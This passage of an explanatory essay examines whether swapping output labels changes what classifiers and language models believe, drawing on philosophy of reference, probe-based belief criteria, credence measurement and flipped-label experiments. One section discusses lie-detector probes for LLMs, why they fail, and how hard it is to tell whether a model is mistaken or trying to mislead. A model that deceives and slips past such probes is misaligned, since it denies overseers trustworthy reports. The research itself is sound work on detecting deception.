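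Putnam himself rejected that conclusion as absurd, as Tim Button notes in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument*. He blamed it on metaphysical realism, the view that the world is as it is however anyone thinks about it. In the best-known reply, the philosopher David Lewis argues that the world makes some interpretations better than others. Cats really do resemble one another, whereas cats\* are a jumble of cherries, cats and quarks. On Lewis's view, words refer to natural groupings where they can, so "cat" refers to cats.

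Putnam objected to proposals like this that any theory of reference is itself a set of sentences, which could also be reinterpreted. Lewis and others replied that reference has to meet the constraint itself, not just make a description of the constraint true. Similarly, adding the line "these labels are correct" to a file with switched labels would not correct them, even if the line is true on some strange reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001, last revised in 2025), most philosophers seem to side with Lewis, although it is an open question whether newer versions of Putnam's argument escape the reply.

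Naturalness helps with part of the puzzle about unit 1. "Cat" is a much more natural grouping than "a cat, or one of those four dogs, or that fox", so the causal account can use Lewis's idea to count the five other wins as errors. But "cat" and "dog" are equally natural, so something else has to determine which one the unit stands for, such as the fact that cats usually make it win. Williams (2007) defends Lewis's reply as a consequence of his general view of simplicity, but also describes conditions under which it would give words the wrong reference.

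### Switching a language model's vocabulary

Unlike an image classifier, a language model takes its own output as input. As Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model.

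Suppose someone swaps "cat" and "dog" in the output vocabulary only. Given the text "My pet barks, so it must be a", the model gives its highest score to the unit that used to print "dog", which now prints "cat". The scores for this first token are the same as they would be without the switch. The next input is then "My pet barks, so it must be a cat", with "cat" encoded as usual, so the later scores generally differ. If someone permuted the whole output vocabulary, each step would add another unrelated word, and the text would soon be nonsense.

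The label-switching argument therefore applies to the first token of a language model's reply, or to a test with one-token answers. In a longer reply, a switch on the output side can change confidence as well as accuracy.

The result is quite different if someone makes the same exchange on the input side too. The model now treats the written word "cat" exactly as it used to treat "dog". Asked which animal barks, it answers "cat", and asked what sound a cat makes, it answers "woof". If $\sigma$ is the permutation of the vocabulary, then for any text $x$ and next token $y$,

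$$p_{\text{new}}(\sigma(y) \mid \sigma(x)) = p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x).$$

The label switch is a consistent cipher. If it covers the whole vocabulary, a question in plain English reaches the model as gibberish. But someone with the key could encode the question, decode the reply, and get the same answers with the same probabilities as before.

On a role account, the cipher changes only spelling. It preserves every relation among the model's internal states, and "cat" now has the whole role that "dog" had. So when the model answers that a cat barks, it gives a true answer in an unusual language. Someone who thinks that words get their reference from the community's history could disagree, because users will read the answer as English, and in English it is false. Which view is right about this case would depend on whether the model belongs to the community, a question Mandelkern and Linzen leave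 open, since a model that uses "cat" for dogs is at least not following the community's use of that word.

The output-only switch is harder for a role account to handle. It changes nothing inside the network during a single step. But when a model generates text, part of a state's role is what it contributes to later steps, and a state that used to add "dog" to the text now adds "cat". If role includes this effect through the text, the switch has disrupted it, and no single reinterpretation can restore it, because "cat" would have to mean dog when the model writes it and cat when the model reads it back.

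Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, uses a related case to argue that language models do not understand anything. In this case, two communities live in such different worlds that they share no concepts. By coincidence, their languages have the same vocabulary, and each word has the same probability of following a given text in both languages. A model trained on one community's text would be identical to a model trained on the other's, so nothing either model learned could determine which community's concepts its words express.

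This is a good objection to the idea that word statistics alone fix what words refer to, but it proves less than Nissani claims. Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that the source of the training text determines what the words refer to, whether or not the model can distinguish one source from another. It is also doubtful that a second world could have the same word probabilities as the first. Nissani argues that it could because what exists is possible, but the existence of one language with those probabilities does not show that a completely different set of concepts could produce them too.

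Real languages seem to have too much structure for that kind of mix-up to be likely. Piantadosi and Hill cite work that matched words across languages well enough to translate between them, starting with no information about which words corresponded. The method relied on the pattern of relations among words in each language. Comparing the model's internal states with those of an ordinary English model might break the cipher in the same way. An image classifier with three outputs has much less of a pattern to match.

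### Reading the names from the weights

If a network's weights carry traces of what each unit detects, someone might be able to recover the units' names from the weights alone. Two studies tested this in November 2026, after a report that language models can read and edit the weights of small networks.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of some small image networks as plain text, without images, class names or tools. Claude correctly named all ten outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10. But it added that "the weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which". It had relied on the usual order of the classes to tell cat from dog.

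Ahmed then reordered the outputs of the same network, moving the four vehicle classes to positions that animals normally occupy. Claude found the four outputs that belonged together, but gave them the names that usually go in those positions. It labeled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong. This was one run, with a prompt that asked mainly which dataset the network came from. Claude also had to work through about 125,000 numbers without a calculator, so a better-equipped reader might have done better.

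In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) ran a larger test in which the language model GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. They shuffled the outputs of classifiers for 12 cat and dog breeds, which formed four groups of three look-alikes. They gave Astra the weights and the list of breeds, and in some versions the names of a few outputs, but no photographs. Astra passed only if it named every output correctly.

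| Names supplied | Networks passed | Remaining outputs named correctly | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 of 10 | 44 of 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 6 of 10 | 56 of 70 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 of 10 | 60 of 90 | 10 |
| None | 1 of 10 | 49 of 120 | 10 |

The last column is always 10 because randomly assigning names gets one output right per network on average, however many outputs are left. Astra did much better than that even with no names supplied, getting 49 out of 120 right. But a reader who put every output in the right look-alike group and then guessed within the groups would average 40, which is not far below Astra's score.

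Astra grouped outputs with similar weights, then traced faint color cues back through the network to tell similar breeds apart. A program of about 40 lines with a table of breed traits did better, passing 9 of the 10 networks when it had seven names, 7 when it had five, and 5 when it had three. So the weights contain clues about what each unit detects, but using them requires knowing what the breeds look like.

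Someone who knows what cats look like might detect a label switch by noticing that the unit called "dog" responds to the features of cats. This is compatible with the label-switching argument, which covers measures computed from the network alone. Knowledge of what cats look like comes from outside the network, as a labelled photograph does.

Photographs might make the task much easier. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani did not test this with the shuffled outputs, but they varied the number of photographs in a different task. They trained classifiers of eight breeds on partly mixed-up labels and asked Astra which output each classifier favored for each breed. Astra knew the general rule used to mix the labels.

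| Labelled photographs per breed | Networks passed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 of 10 |
| 1 | 3 of 10 |
| 2 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | 5 of 10 |
| 8 | 6 of 10 |

These results suggest that a few photographs are a noisy guide. Astra tended to fail when it trusted the classifier's answers to those photographs over the rule it already knew. The drop from 7 to 3 could easily be chance, so the results do not show that photographs do harm.

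Newer models may be much better at this kind of work. In the same benchmark, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani compared several models on 15 test cases that depended on unseen photographs. Astra passed 1 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 14. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because the researchers chose cases on which Astra did especially badly.

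## Whether accuracy belongs in the definition of belief

Even if unit 1 still means "cat" after the switch, the network may not believe anything, since a road sign also has a meaning but no beliefs. Whether a label switch changes what a model believes depends on what sort of state counts as a belief, and on whether such a state has to be mostly right.

### Four candidate definitions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, last revised in 2023) describes belief as the attitude we have when we take something to be true. Philosophers disagree about what that attitude involves, and their accounts suggest several ways to define a classifier's belief.

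The simplest definition treats the named answer and its probability as the belief. On this definition, the model believes to degree 0.665 that the photograph shows a cat before the labels are switched, and believes to the same degree that the photograph shows a dog afterward.

Many philosophers instead identify a belief with an internal state that represents something and plays the right role in the system. Fred Dretske thinks a system represents a fact if some part of it has the function of being in a certain state only when that fact holds. Some marine bacteria contain magnets that guide them down to water with little oxygen, so on his view they represent the direction of safe water. He doesn't think the bacteria have beliefs, because they lack a large set of such systems, acquired partly through learning. An image network learned to represent cats, but its representations have far fewer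 connections to each other than an animal's. If the network's internal states are beliefs at all, renaming its units doesn't change them.

Dispositionalists judge belief by behavior. If an alien called Rudolfo moved to the United States and became a tax lawyer and football fan, he would seem to believe that a field goal is worth three points, whatever was going on inside his head. A classifier usually acts by printing a word, and after the labels are switched it prints "dog" for cats. But if unit 1 is also wired to a cat flap, the flap still opens for cats. The model then acts partly as though it sees a cat and partly as though it sees a dog.

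Belief could also be defined as whatever internal state best explains a model's success. Switching the labels doesn't change that state, but it makes the model much less successful. In the earlier example of 100 photographs, switching "cat" and "dog" leaves 37 right answers and 63 wrong ones. The same internal states still explain most of the results, including the errors, since 58 of the 63 errors are cats and dogs that the network had sorted correctly.

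| Definition of belief | Effect of exchanging "cat" and "dog" |
|---|---|
| The named answer and its probability | Same strength, new content |
| An internal state that sorts inputs | No change |
| A disposition to behave | Depends on which behavior counts |
| The state that best explains success | No change in the state, but less success to explain |

### Belief as whatever predicts the outputs

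Interpretationists, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett, say that a system has a belief if attributing it helps an observer predict what the system will do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, three about how likely something was and 13 that required a decision.

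Their method assumes that one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 replies. When the model states a probability, the figure should equal $z$ on average. For decision $j$, the chance of a "yes" follows

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The correct answer appears nowhere in this definition. A model could be wrong about every patient and still have a well-defined $z$.

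For the most capable models, an observer who knew only some of the replies could predict the rest well, ranking cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept these results and still deny that $z$ is a belief.

If someone swapped "yes" and "no" in a model's decisions but left its stated probabilities unchanged, a model that reports a 95% chance of disease would tend to refuse the test. No single $z$ can fit both kinds of reply while every $\beta_j$ stays positive, so the model would look incoherent.

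If the exchange also turns every stated probability $p$ into $1-p$, the replies are consistent with one another again. Replacing $z$ with $1-z$ and changing the sign of each $\alpha_j$ fits them exactly as well as before. On this definition, each belief is reversed but remains as far from one half as it was.

An observer could still notice the reversal without knowing which patients were ill, but would need to know what the instructions mean. Some of the questions tell the model to say "yes" whenever the probability passes a threshold, such as 10%, and the strongest model came close to doing so. After the full exchange, it would seem to say "yes" only above 90%, and raising the threshold in the instructions would produce more "yes" answers instead of fewer. The best prediction would then come from assuming that the model's beliefs are unchanged and its replies are reversed.

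### The four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behavior alone can reveal a language model's beliefs. To learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely, we can offer a dollar if one of them happens or a dollar if the other does. A language model can't collect the dollar, and it may not care about money. Researchers can, however, inspect everything inside it. They can therefore look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model relies on when it chooses its output. They read this state with a probe. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling the state belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

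- **Accuracy:** what the probe decodes is mostly right on questions to which the model should know the answers.
- **Coherence:** the decoded beliefs are consistent with one another, including across rewordings and combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same decoding method works for different subjects, such as cities and plants.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state in the way one would expect of a belief.

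The main reason given for requiring accuracy is that beliefs are supposed to explain why language models perform so well. If a model represented truth badly and this made no difference to its performance, there would be little point in calling the representation a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable, meaning that they fit its evidence. This has some appeal because developers control the evidence and could trick a model into believing almost anything. A model trained on an encyclopedia with every capital city changed, for example, might reasonably believe that Lyon is the capital of France. But it is hard to say which falsehoods would be reasonable for a model trained on most of the good text on the internet. Reasonable beliefs also explain a model's success only when they are true. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore keep accuracy as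 the general rule, but allow that reasonableness might suit models trained on specially prepared text.

The accuracy requirement covers only easy questions with settled answers. A model can meet it while holding mistaken views about free will or the effects of monetary policy. Researchers could not use such questions anyway, because they don't agree on the answers.

### Charity and the switched classifier

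This restriction to easy questions comes from a philosophical tradition about how to understand strangers. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) describes a friend who sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast in a different position. The friend may have a false belief about the mast, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" for what other people call a ketch.

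We can usually settle such cases because we share most of a language with our friends. Someone interpreting a completely unknown language has no such help. Which sentences speakers accept as true depends on what their words mean and what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson concludes that the interpreter must start by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, an assumption known as the principle of charity. He thinks charity "is not an option", because without it interpreters could not identify any beliefs, true or false.

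Interpreting a classifier charitably, by choosing the word meanings that make its answers most accurate, undoes a label switch. An interpreter who knows no English would have to work out what "cat", "dog" and "fox" mean from the switched classifier's answers. Under the six possible dictionaries, the classifier is right about 88, 37, 33, 30, 7 or 5 of the 100 photographs. A charitable interpreter picks the first dictionary and concludes that "dog" is the classifier's word for cats. The accuracies under all the dictionaries average $1/k$ for $k$ classes, so the best one is always at least $1/k$, and an interpreter who follows this rule could never discover a classifier that is wrong about everything.

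We know English, and we may know that someone edited the list. Davidson leaves room for errors that we can explain, so we could give the printed word its usual meaning and call the answer false. But the edited list would explain the error, so we would have no reason to think that the network had mistaken a cat for a dog. Davidson adds that when other people seem to think differently from us, no general principle can force us to decide whether they differ in their beliefs or in their concepts. That seems right for a classifier with three outputs, because we cannot question it further.

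Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines getting to know a stranger, Karl, from scratch, and wants to state Karl's beliefs both in Karl's language and in ours. Karl might accept the sentence "ownsnay isyay itewhay", and we would want to know whether he believes that snow is white. Described in these two ways, the switched classifier's answer is "dog" in its own language and "cat" in ours.

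Lewis's principle of charity is also less demanding than Davidson's. As Herrmann and Levinstein note, Lewis would attribute to Karl even the mistakes we would have made with Karl's evidence and training. This is close to the reasonableness standard they reject. Under Lewis's principle, the model with the altered encyclopedia could have false beliefs about capital cities, whereas a standard requiring agreement with the facts would count against its having such beliefs.

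In a postscript to *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis allows that a mental state may completely fail to play its defining role, as long as such cases are exceptional. This suggests that if someone relabels one of a thousand running copies of a network, the state in that copy could still be the belief that there is a cat, because the same state plays that belief's role in the other 999. The argument would not work if someone relabelled every copy.

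### Accuracy of the decoded state

The accuracy criterion applies to what a probe decodes from inside the model, which need not match what the model prints. For the 100 photographs, the difference looks like this:

| What we mark against the answer key | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| The printed answers | 88% | 37% |
| Internal scores, decoded with the original names | 88% | 88% |
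| Internal scores, decoded with the edited list | 37% | 37% |

The switched classifier therefore passes the accuracy test as well as before, provided the decoder keeps the original names. A new probe trained on correctly labelled photographs after the switch would learn that high scores on unit 1 go with cats, regardless of the name the list gives that unit. So on Herrmann and Levinstein's view, the fall in the model's performance is no reason to think that it has lost its beliefs or acquired false ones.

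But a decoder also maps its outputs to labels, and researchers choose that mapping using the correct answers. The criterion is still met after the labels are switched partly because this choice undoes the switch. The result shows that the network still separates cats from dogs, but not whether it ever linked either group to a label.

Uniformity limits how much a researcher can correct by relabeling. Suppose a language model marks true sentences about cities with a high value and true sentences about plants with a low one. A researcher could decode both by reversing the scale for plants, but Herrmann and Levinstein count this as two different decoding methods, so the representation is not uniform. Reversing the scale for every subject would not change how uniform the representation is.

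### Why neither accuracy nor coherence is enough

A probe can be accurate without detecting a belief. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann re-examined a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained probes on labelled true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested each one on a subject left out of its training data. The results were impressive, and Levinstein and Herrmann obtained similar ones on LLaMA 30b, another language model.

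The original datasets contained almost no negations. When the researchers tested the probes on sentences like "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of six did worse than chance. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Adding 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data did not fix the problem, even though the training data then included the positive version of every test sentence.

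This failure is worse than a label switch, because reversing a probe that is right 40% of the time makes it right only 60% of the time. The probes had apparently learned a property that correlates with truth in simple sentences, possibly "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would classify every negated sentence as false, and since about half of those sentences were true, it would be right about half the time.

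More varied training data would rule out that property but not others, such as "true and easy to check online" or "accepted by most scientists". These properties match truth on almost any question whose answer researchers know well enough to label. The experiment is limited, however, because it used only layers at or near the end of the network. A reader of the post replied that middle layers would probably work better. Another reader agreed, and reported that the best probe on a later model with 80 layers was at layer 22.

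Researchers can check coherence, unlike accuracy, without knowing any answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer who is 70% sure that it is must be 30% sure that it isn't. Contrast-consistent search uses this rule to train probes. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained these probes on simple facts and their negations, the probes satisfied the rule almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate, and the lowest possible score was 50%. Some had only learned to tell which sentence in each pair contained the negation.

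More logic would help, but only up to a point. Consider a possible world just like ours except that Lyon is the capital of France. The property of being true in that world obeys every law of logic and probability. A probe that detected it would be perfectly coherent and wrong about France. Levinstein and Herrmann make a similar argument about mixed properties. Let $S$ be a sentence and $B$ the claim that most people believe it. Then

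$$P(S \text{ and } B) + P(\text{not } S \text{ or not } B) = 1,$$

so the probability of being "true and widely believed" also has a complement with which it adds up to one. This example is weaker than the possible world, because a probe would have to look for different properties in the two sentences of a pair. Their probes could do that, though, since some had learned to detect negation.

### Credences in language models

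The discussion so far has mostly treated belief as yes or no. The label-switching argument is about confidence, so credence, or degree of belief, is the better comparison. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) defend three claims about credences in these models.

They argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. Many of these scientists say they want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, which makes sense only if the models have uncertainty to report. A scientist who only wanted useful warnings for users would be satisfied with any well-calibrated number.

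They also think it plausible that language models have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. Probes show that internal states carry information about which sentences are true, but that alone does not make those states beliefs. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true sentences than for false ones, a probe could also predict truth from those desires.

Finally, they claim that even if credences exist, current methods of measuring them may not work. They examine three methods: asking the model how confident it is, asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer, and reading the probability it gives to an affirmative word such as "True".

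Swapping "True" and "False" in the model's output shows how much these methods' results can differ. Suppose that before the swap, all three methods gave a credence of 0.9 that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

| Method | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | How confident are you that Fincher directed it? | 90% | 90% |
| Repeated answers | Who directed it? | "Fincher" 90 times in 100 | "Fincher" 90 times in 100 |
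| Repeated answers | Fincher directed it. True or false? | "True" 90 times in 100 | "True" 10 times in 100 |
| Output probability | Fincher directed it. True or false? | 0.9 for "True" | 0.1 for "True" |

The exchange affects only methods that use the two words. With those methods, the model gives its most likely answer 90% of the time both before and after the exchange, so its confidence in its own answer stays the same, but its apparent credence in a particular proposition reverses. A score-only measure can therefore stay fixed while a measure of credence changes. The first row would be less secure if the model had to answer "True" or "False" before stating its confidence, because it would then read its own altered answer.

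In practice, a model also spreads its probability over words other than "True" and "False". Keeling and Street consider three rules for turning these probabilities into a credence. Suppose the model gives 0.60 to "True", 0.12 to "Yes", 0.06 to "False", 0.02 to "No", 0.15 to "probably" and 0.05 to irrelevant words, and someone then swaps only "True" and "False".

| Rule for the credence | Before | After |
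|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Total for all affirmative words | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Affirmative total as a share of affirmative and negative words | 0.90 | 0.225 |

The last rule would give 0.10 if the exchange were complete, but "Yes" and "No" have not been exchanged. Keeling and Street reject all three rules for reasons unrelated to switching labels. The first ignores synonyms. The second gives a claim and its denial credences that do not add up to one. The third ignores "probably", which also expresses an opinion, and there is no obvious way to combine a 0.15 probability of saying "probably" with a 0.60 probability of saying "True". The probabilities can also change when someone rewords the question.

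### Mental states and patterns of choice

Whether the exchange changes the credence depends on what a credence is. Mentalists regard it as a real psychological state that helps cause behavior. Keeling and Street think researchers who study language models have this view in mind, since those researchers hope credences will explain how a model works. On this view, the exchange leaves the credence at 0.9, and the true-or-false tests are off by 0.8.

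Keeling and Street's discussion of temperature supports this reading. Temperature is the number that divides a language model's logits, and users can set it to make the model's answers more or less consistent. With two possible answers at 0.9 and 0.1, doubling the temperature changes the figures to 0.75 and 0.25. Keeling and Street argue that a user's setting cannot change a credence stored in the model's weights, so the setting must distort the measurement. They suggest using the temperature from training. A label map is just as external to the weights, so by the same reasoning the map from training would be the right one to use.

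Behaviorists say that a credence is just a convenient summary of an agent's choices, so they might seem to have to accept a credence of 0.1 after the exchange. Suppose the model is asked to judge the statement "The first option is better", where the first option pays a dollar if Fincher directed the film and the second pays a dollar if he didn't. It now says "False", as if it doubted that Fincher was the director.

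But if the options are a dollar and nothing, it also says "False". Someone who prefers to receive nothing, and who picks the second bet, presumably expects that bet to lose. In general, an agent that maximizes expected utility ranks options by $\sum_s P(s)\,u(s)$, where $P(s)$ is its credence in state $s$ and $u(s)$ is how much it values the result. Reversing every choice is the same as replacing $u$ with $-u$:

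$$\sum_s P(s)\,[-u(s)] = -\sum_s P(s)\,u(s).$$

The credences don't change, so a behaviorist who looked at enough choices would conclude that the model still thinks Fincher directed the film and now dislikes money. If only some of its choices depended on the swapped words, those choices would conflict with the rest, and there might be no single set of credences and desires that fits them all.

This assumes that we can interpret a model's choices. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we know roughly what animals want, such as food and safety, and can use this to work out what they believe. We know much less about what language models want, if they want anything. In conversation, there is also no clear line between what they say and what they do. When a person says one thing and does another, the action is usually better evidence of what they believe,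 but when a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two statements to compare. A model that calls every true sentence false might have false beliefs, want to mislead us, or have its "true" and "false" outputs swapped.

### Room for systematic error

The main objection to putting accuracy in the definition of belief is that people can be wrong about a whole subject and still have beliefs about it. Someone who grew up with bad maps may have firm views about geography, act on them, and draw sensible conclusions from them. Philosophers known as normativists say that a belief is correct only if it is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this makes a false belief defective, but it is still a belief.

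Herrmann and Levinstein agree that models can have false beliefs. They want researchers to develop a method using true beliefs and later use it to find false ones. Uniformity makes this possible. A researcher could build a probe from facts about plants and numbers, confirm that it works on new facts of the same kinds, and then apply it to the model with the altered encyclopedia. If the probe marked "Lyon is the capital of France" as true, that would be good evidence of a false belief. Accuracy on plants and numbers helps the researcher find the right state, but the belief about Lyon doesn't have to be accurate to count as a belief.

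Accuracy is better treated as evidence of belief than as part of its definition. If a model's state matches the facts on thousands of varied questions, it is probably related to truth, because few other properties would match so well. But a belief might also fail to match the facts if the model had poor evidence.

Accuracy stops being evidence of what a model believes when the model is wrong about everything. Suppose developers negate every factual sentence in a model's training text, so that the model learns "Paris is not the capital of France" and "Lyon is in Germany". A researcher who looks for an accurate probe may find a state that separates true sentences from false ones, and will naturally label the end of the scale that matches the facts "true". The model would then appear to be right about everything. Davidson would accept this result and say that "not" no longer means *not* in the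 model's language. Anyone who thinks the model is massively mistaken needs another way to decide which end it takes to be true, such as checking which one it relies on when it reasons and acts.

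## Experiments that change the labels, the definitions or the facts

Editing a classifier's list of label names after training cannot change its scores, so no experiment is needed. But researchers have changed labels when the change can affect the model, such as before training or inside a prompt, and confidence sometimes changes. Others have taught models false facts, which makes it possible to compare a false belief with a changed label.

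### Random labels before training

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label. A network with 1.6 million weights learned all of these labels, but it classified 9.78% of new images correctly, about the same as guessing. When trained in the same way on the real labels, it classified 85.75% of new images correctly. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels.

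Networks that do well on new images when trained on real labels can also fit random labels, which follow no rule. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that this undermines one earlier explanation of their success on new images, that they could learn only fairly simple rules.

A network that has learned random labels has a training loss near zero, which requires it to give each training image's assigned label a probability near 1. Its answers on those images are all correct under the random labels, but only about 10% are correct under the original ones. The same probabilities therefore correspond to two very different accuracies, as in the label switch.

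Renaming the outputs wouldn't make this network good at new images, because each training image got its own random label. If Zhang and colleagues had instead called every cat "dog" and every dog "cat", the network would have learned the new names as easily as the old ones, and swapping the two names back would have corrected it.

Training on random labels can still be useful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that first learned random labels and then trained on new images with real labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, and the harm came from later layers that had become too specialised. Some of what a network learns therefore depends on the images rather than their labels.

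When only some of the training labels are wrong, confidence can fall faster than accuracy. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports this for a model that chooses among options.

| Wrong labels in training | Average confidence minus accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None added | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, at random | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20%, at random | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
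| 20%, between easily confused options | −7.2 points | 8.9% |
| 40%, at random | −24.3 points | 24.4% |

Suppose there are two options and 40% of the training labels are wrong at random. The best probability for the correct option is then 0.6, because 60% of the labels are correct. A model that picks the highest-scoring option would still choose correctly every time, so it could be 100% accurate with a confidence of only 0.6, which is calibrated to the faulty labels.

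The researchers also fitted the temperature on data with the same faults, which may explain part of the gap. They ran each noisy condition only once.

### Training only on wrong answers

A network trained only on wrong labels can also learn to classify some images correctly. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching about 63% accuracy. Wallace used it to relabel all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on those images and their wrong labels was 49.7% accurate on the real test set.

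Wallace's explanation is that the wrong labels carry information about the first network. Ilyas and colleagues, whose work Wallace was discussing, gave an example in their reply. If the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass as a frog. The second network then learns to associate green with "frog", which helps it classify photographs of real frogs.

In a more extreme version, Wallace trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained only on the clothes and their digit labels classified 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly.

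The effect of wrong labels depends on how they are wrong. Zhang and colleagues' network, trained on random labels, was 9.78% accurate, while Wallace's, trained on another network's mistakes, was 49.7% accurate. If each class had consistently been labeled with another class's name, a network that would otherwise have been 85.75% accurate could have scored at most 14.25%. This network would have learned the most about the images and would be the easiest to correct.

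### Definitions that do not match the task

People can redefine a label in a language model's prompt. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to label online comments from five datasets, each with its own definition of toxic or hateful language, and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. They then replaced the correct definition with one from a different task.

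The definitions can differ a lot. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), their plain-language account of the study, gives the example of one player telling another "you are awful at this". That might count as toxic in an online game, but it isn't hate speech because it doesn't target a protected group.

| Definition in the prompt | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
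| The dataset's own | 82.0% | 88.1% | 6.1 points |
| Hate speech, from Fox News comments | 82.6% | 90.6% | 8.0 points |
| Hate speech, from Twitter | 78.5% | 88.1% | 9.6 points |
| Toxicity, from the GameTox dataset | 79.6% | 86.5% | 6.9 points |
| Offensive language, from the OLID dataset | 81.9% | 89.1% | 7.2 points |
| General toxicity | 81.1% | 85.0% | 3.9 points |
| Gaming toxicity | 76.4% | 88.5% | 12.1 points |

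Accuracy was lowest with the gaming definition, but confidence was slightly higher than with the correct definition. The new definitions did affect the models' answers. The models flagged too few comments when the definition was narrow and too many when it was broad, and the Twitter definition changed 23.1% of the answers they gave without a definition.

Unlike in a label switch, the models' confidence could have changed here because they read the definition, but it hardly did. Casanova and colleagues interpret the stated confidence as certainty about the answer under the instructions, not about whether the instructions are right. This seems reasonable, because a model usually cannot know which definition the user should have supplied.

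Accuracy fell much less than in the thought experiment, from 82.0% to an average of 80.0% across the six substitute definitions. The definitions overlap, and most comments get the same label under several of them. Some of the datasets' labels may also fit another definition better than their own. The choice of definition mattered more for individual datasets. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% with the gaming definition to 78.4% with the Twitter one.

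Confidence helped predict which mistakes would be hard to correct. When the models made an error without a definition, adding the right definition or some examples corrected it 34.8% of the time. The figure was 51.8% for errors made with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, but only 20.8% for those made with confidence above 0.9.

Casanova and colleagues suggest a different check for mismatched definitions. They asked each model to explain a concept such as toxicity in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition. Within a dataset, models with more similar explanations tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41. This check needs no labelled examples, but unlike score-only measures, it uses the correct definition, which must be available.

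### Labels flipped inside the prompt

Users often put a few solved examples in a prompt before their question, and a model can pick up the task from them without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. If every favorable film review in the examples is labeled "negative" and every unfavorable one "positive", the model can either follow the examples or use the words normally.

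In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) found that large models tended to follow the examples in their prompts even when the labels were flipped. With ordinary examples, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was 90.3% accurate on average across several tasks. With all the labels flipped, its accuracy by the original key fell to 22.5%. It would have been 9.7% if the model had reversed every answer. Small models changed their answers much less. Google's PaLM models followed flipped labels less after extra training in following instructions. Their accuracy fell as low as 31% before this training, but did not fall clearly below the 50% expected from guessing after it.

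When a model follows switched labels in the examples it is given, it has done the renaming itself, although the result looks like a label switch. The examples are part of the input, so the scores change, and low accuracy by the old key means high accuracy by the new one. Confidence can change too, as Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) showed in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* by measuring the entropy of the models' probabilities.

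The researchers found that models could learn flipped labels well enough to beat guessing but remained less certain than with ordinary labels. For LLaMa-2 70B, flipping the labels raised entropy by 0.17 on film reviews, 0.40 on financial news and 1.00 on sorting news by topic. For comparison, changing two probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4 raises entropy by 0.35. The gap in certainty remained even when the prompt held as many examples as would fit.

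The models learned "A" for negative and "B" for positive as easily as the reverse. They learned these arbitrary labels more slowly than the ordinary ones but faster than the flipped ones. So the difficulty of learning flipped labels comes from what the model already associates with the words "positive" and "negative". An image classifier's output units have no such associations with the words in the list.

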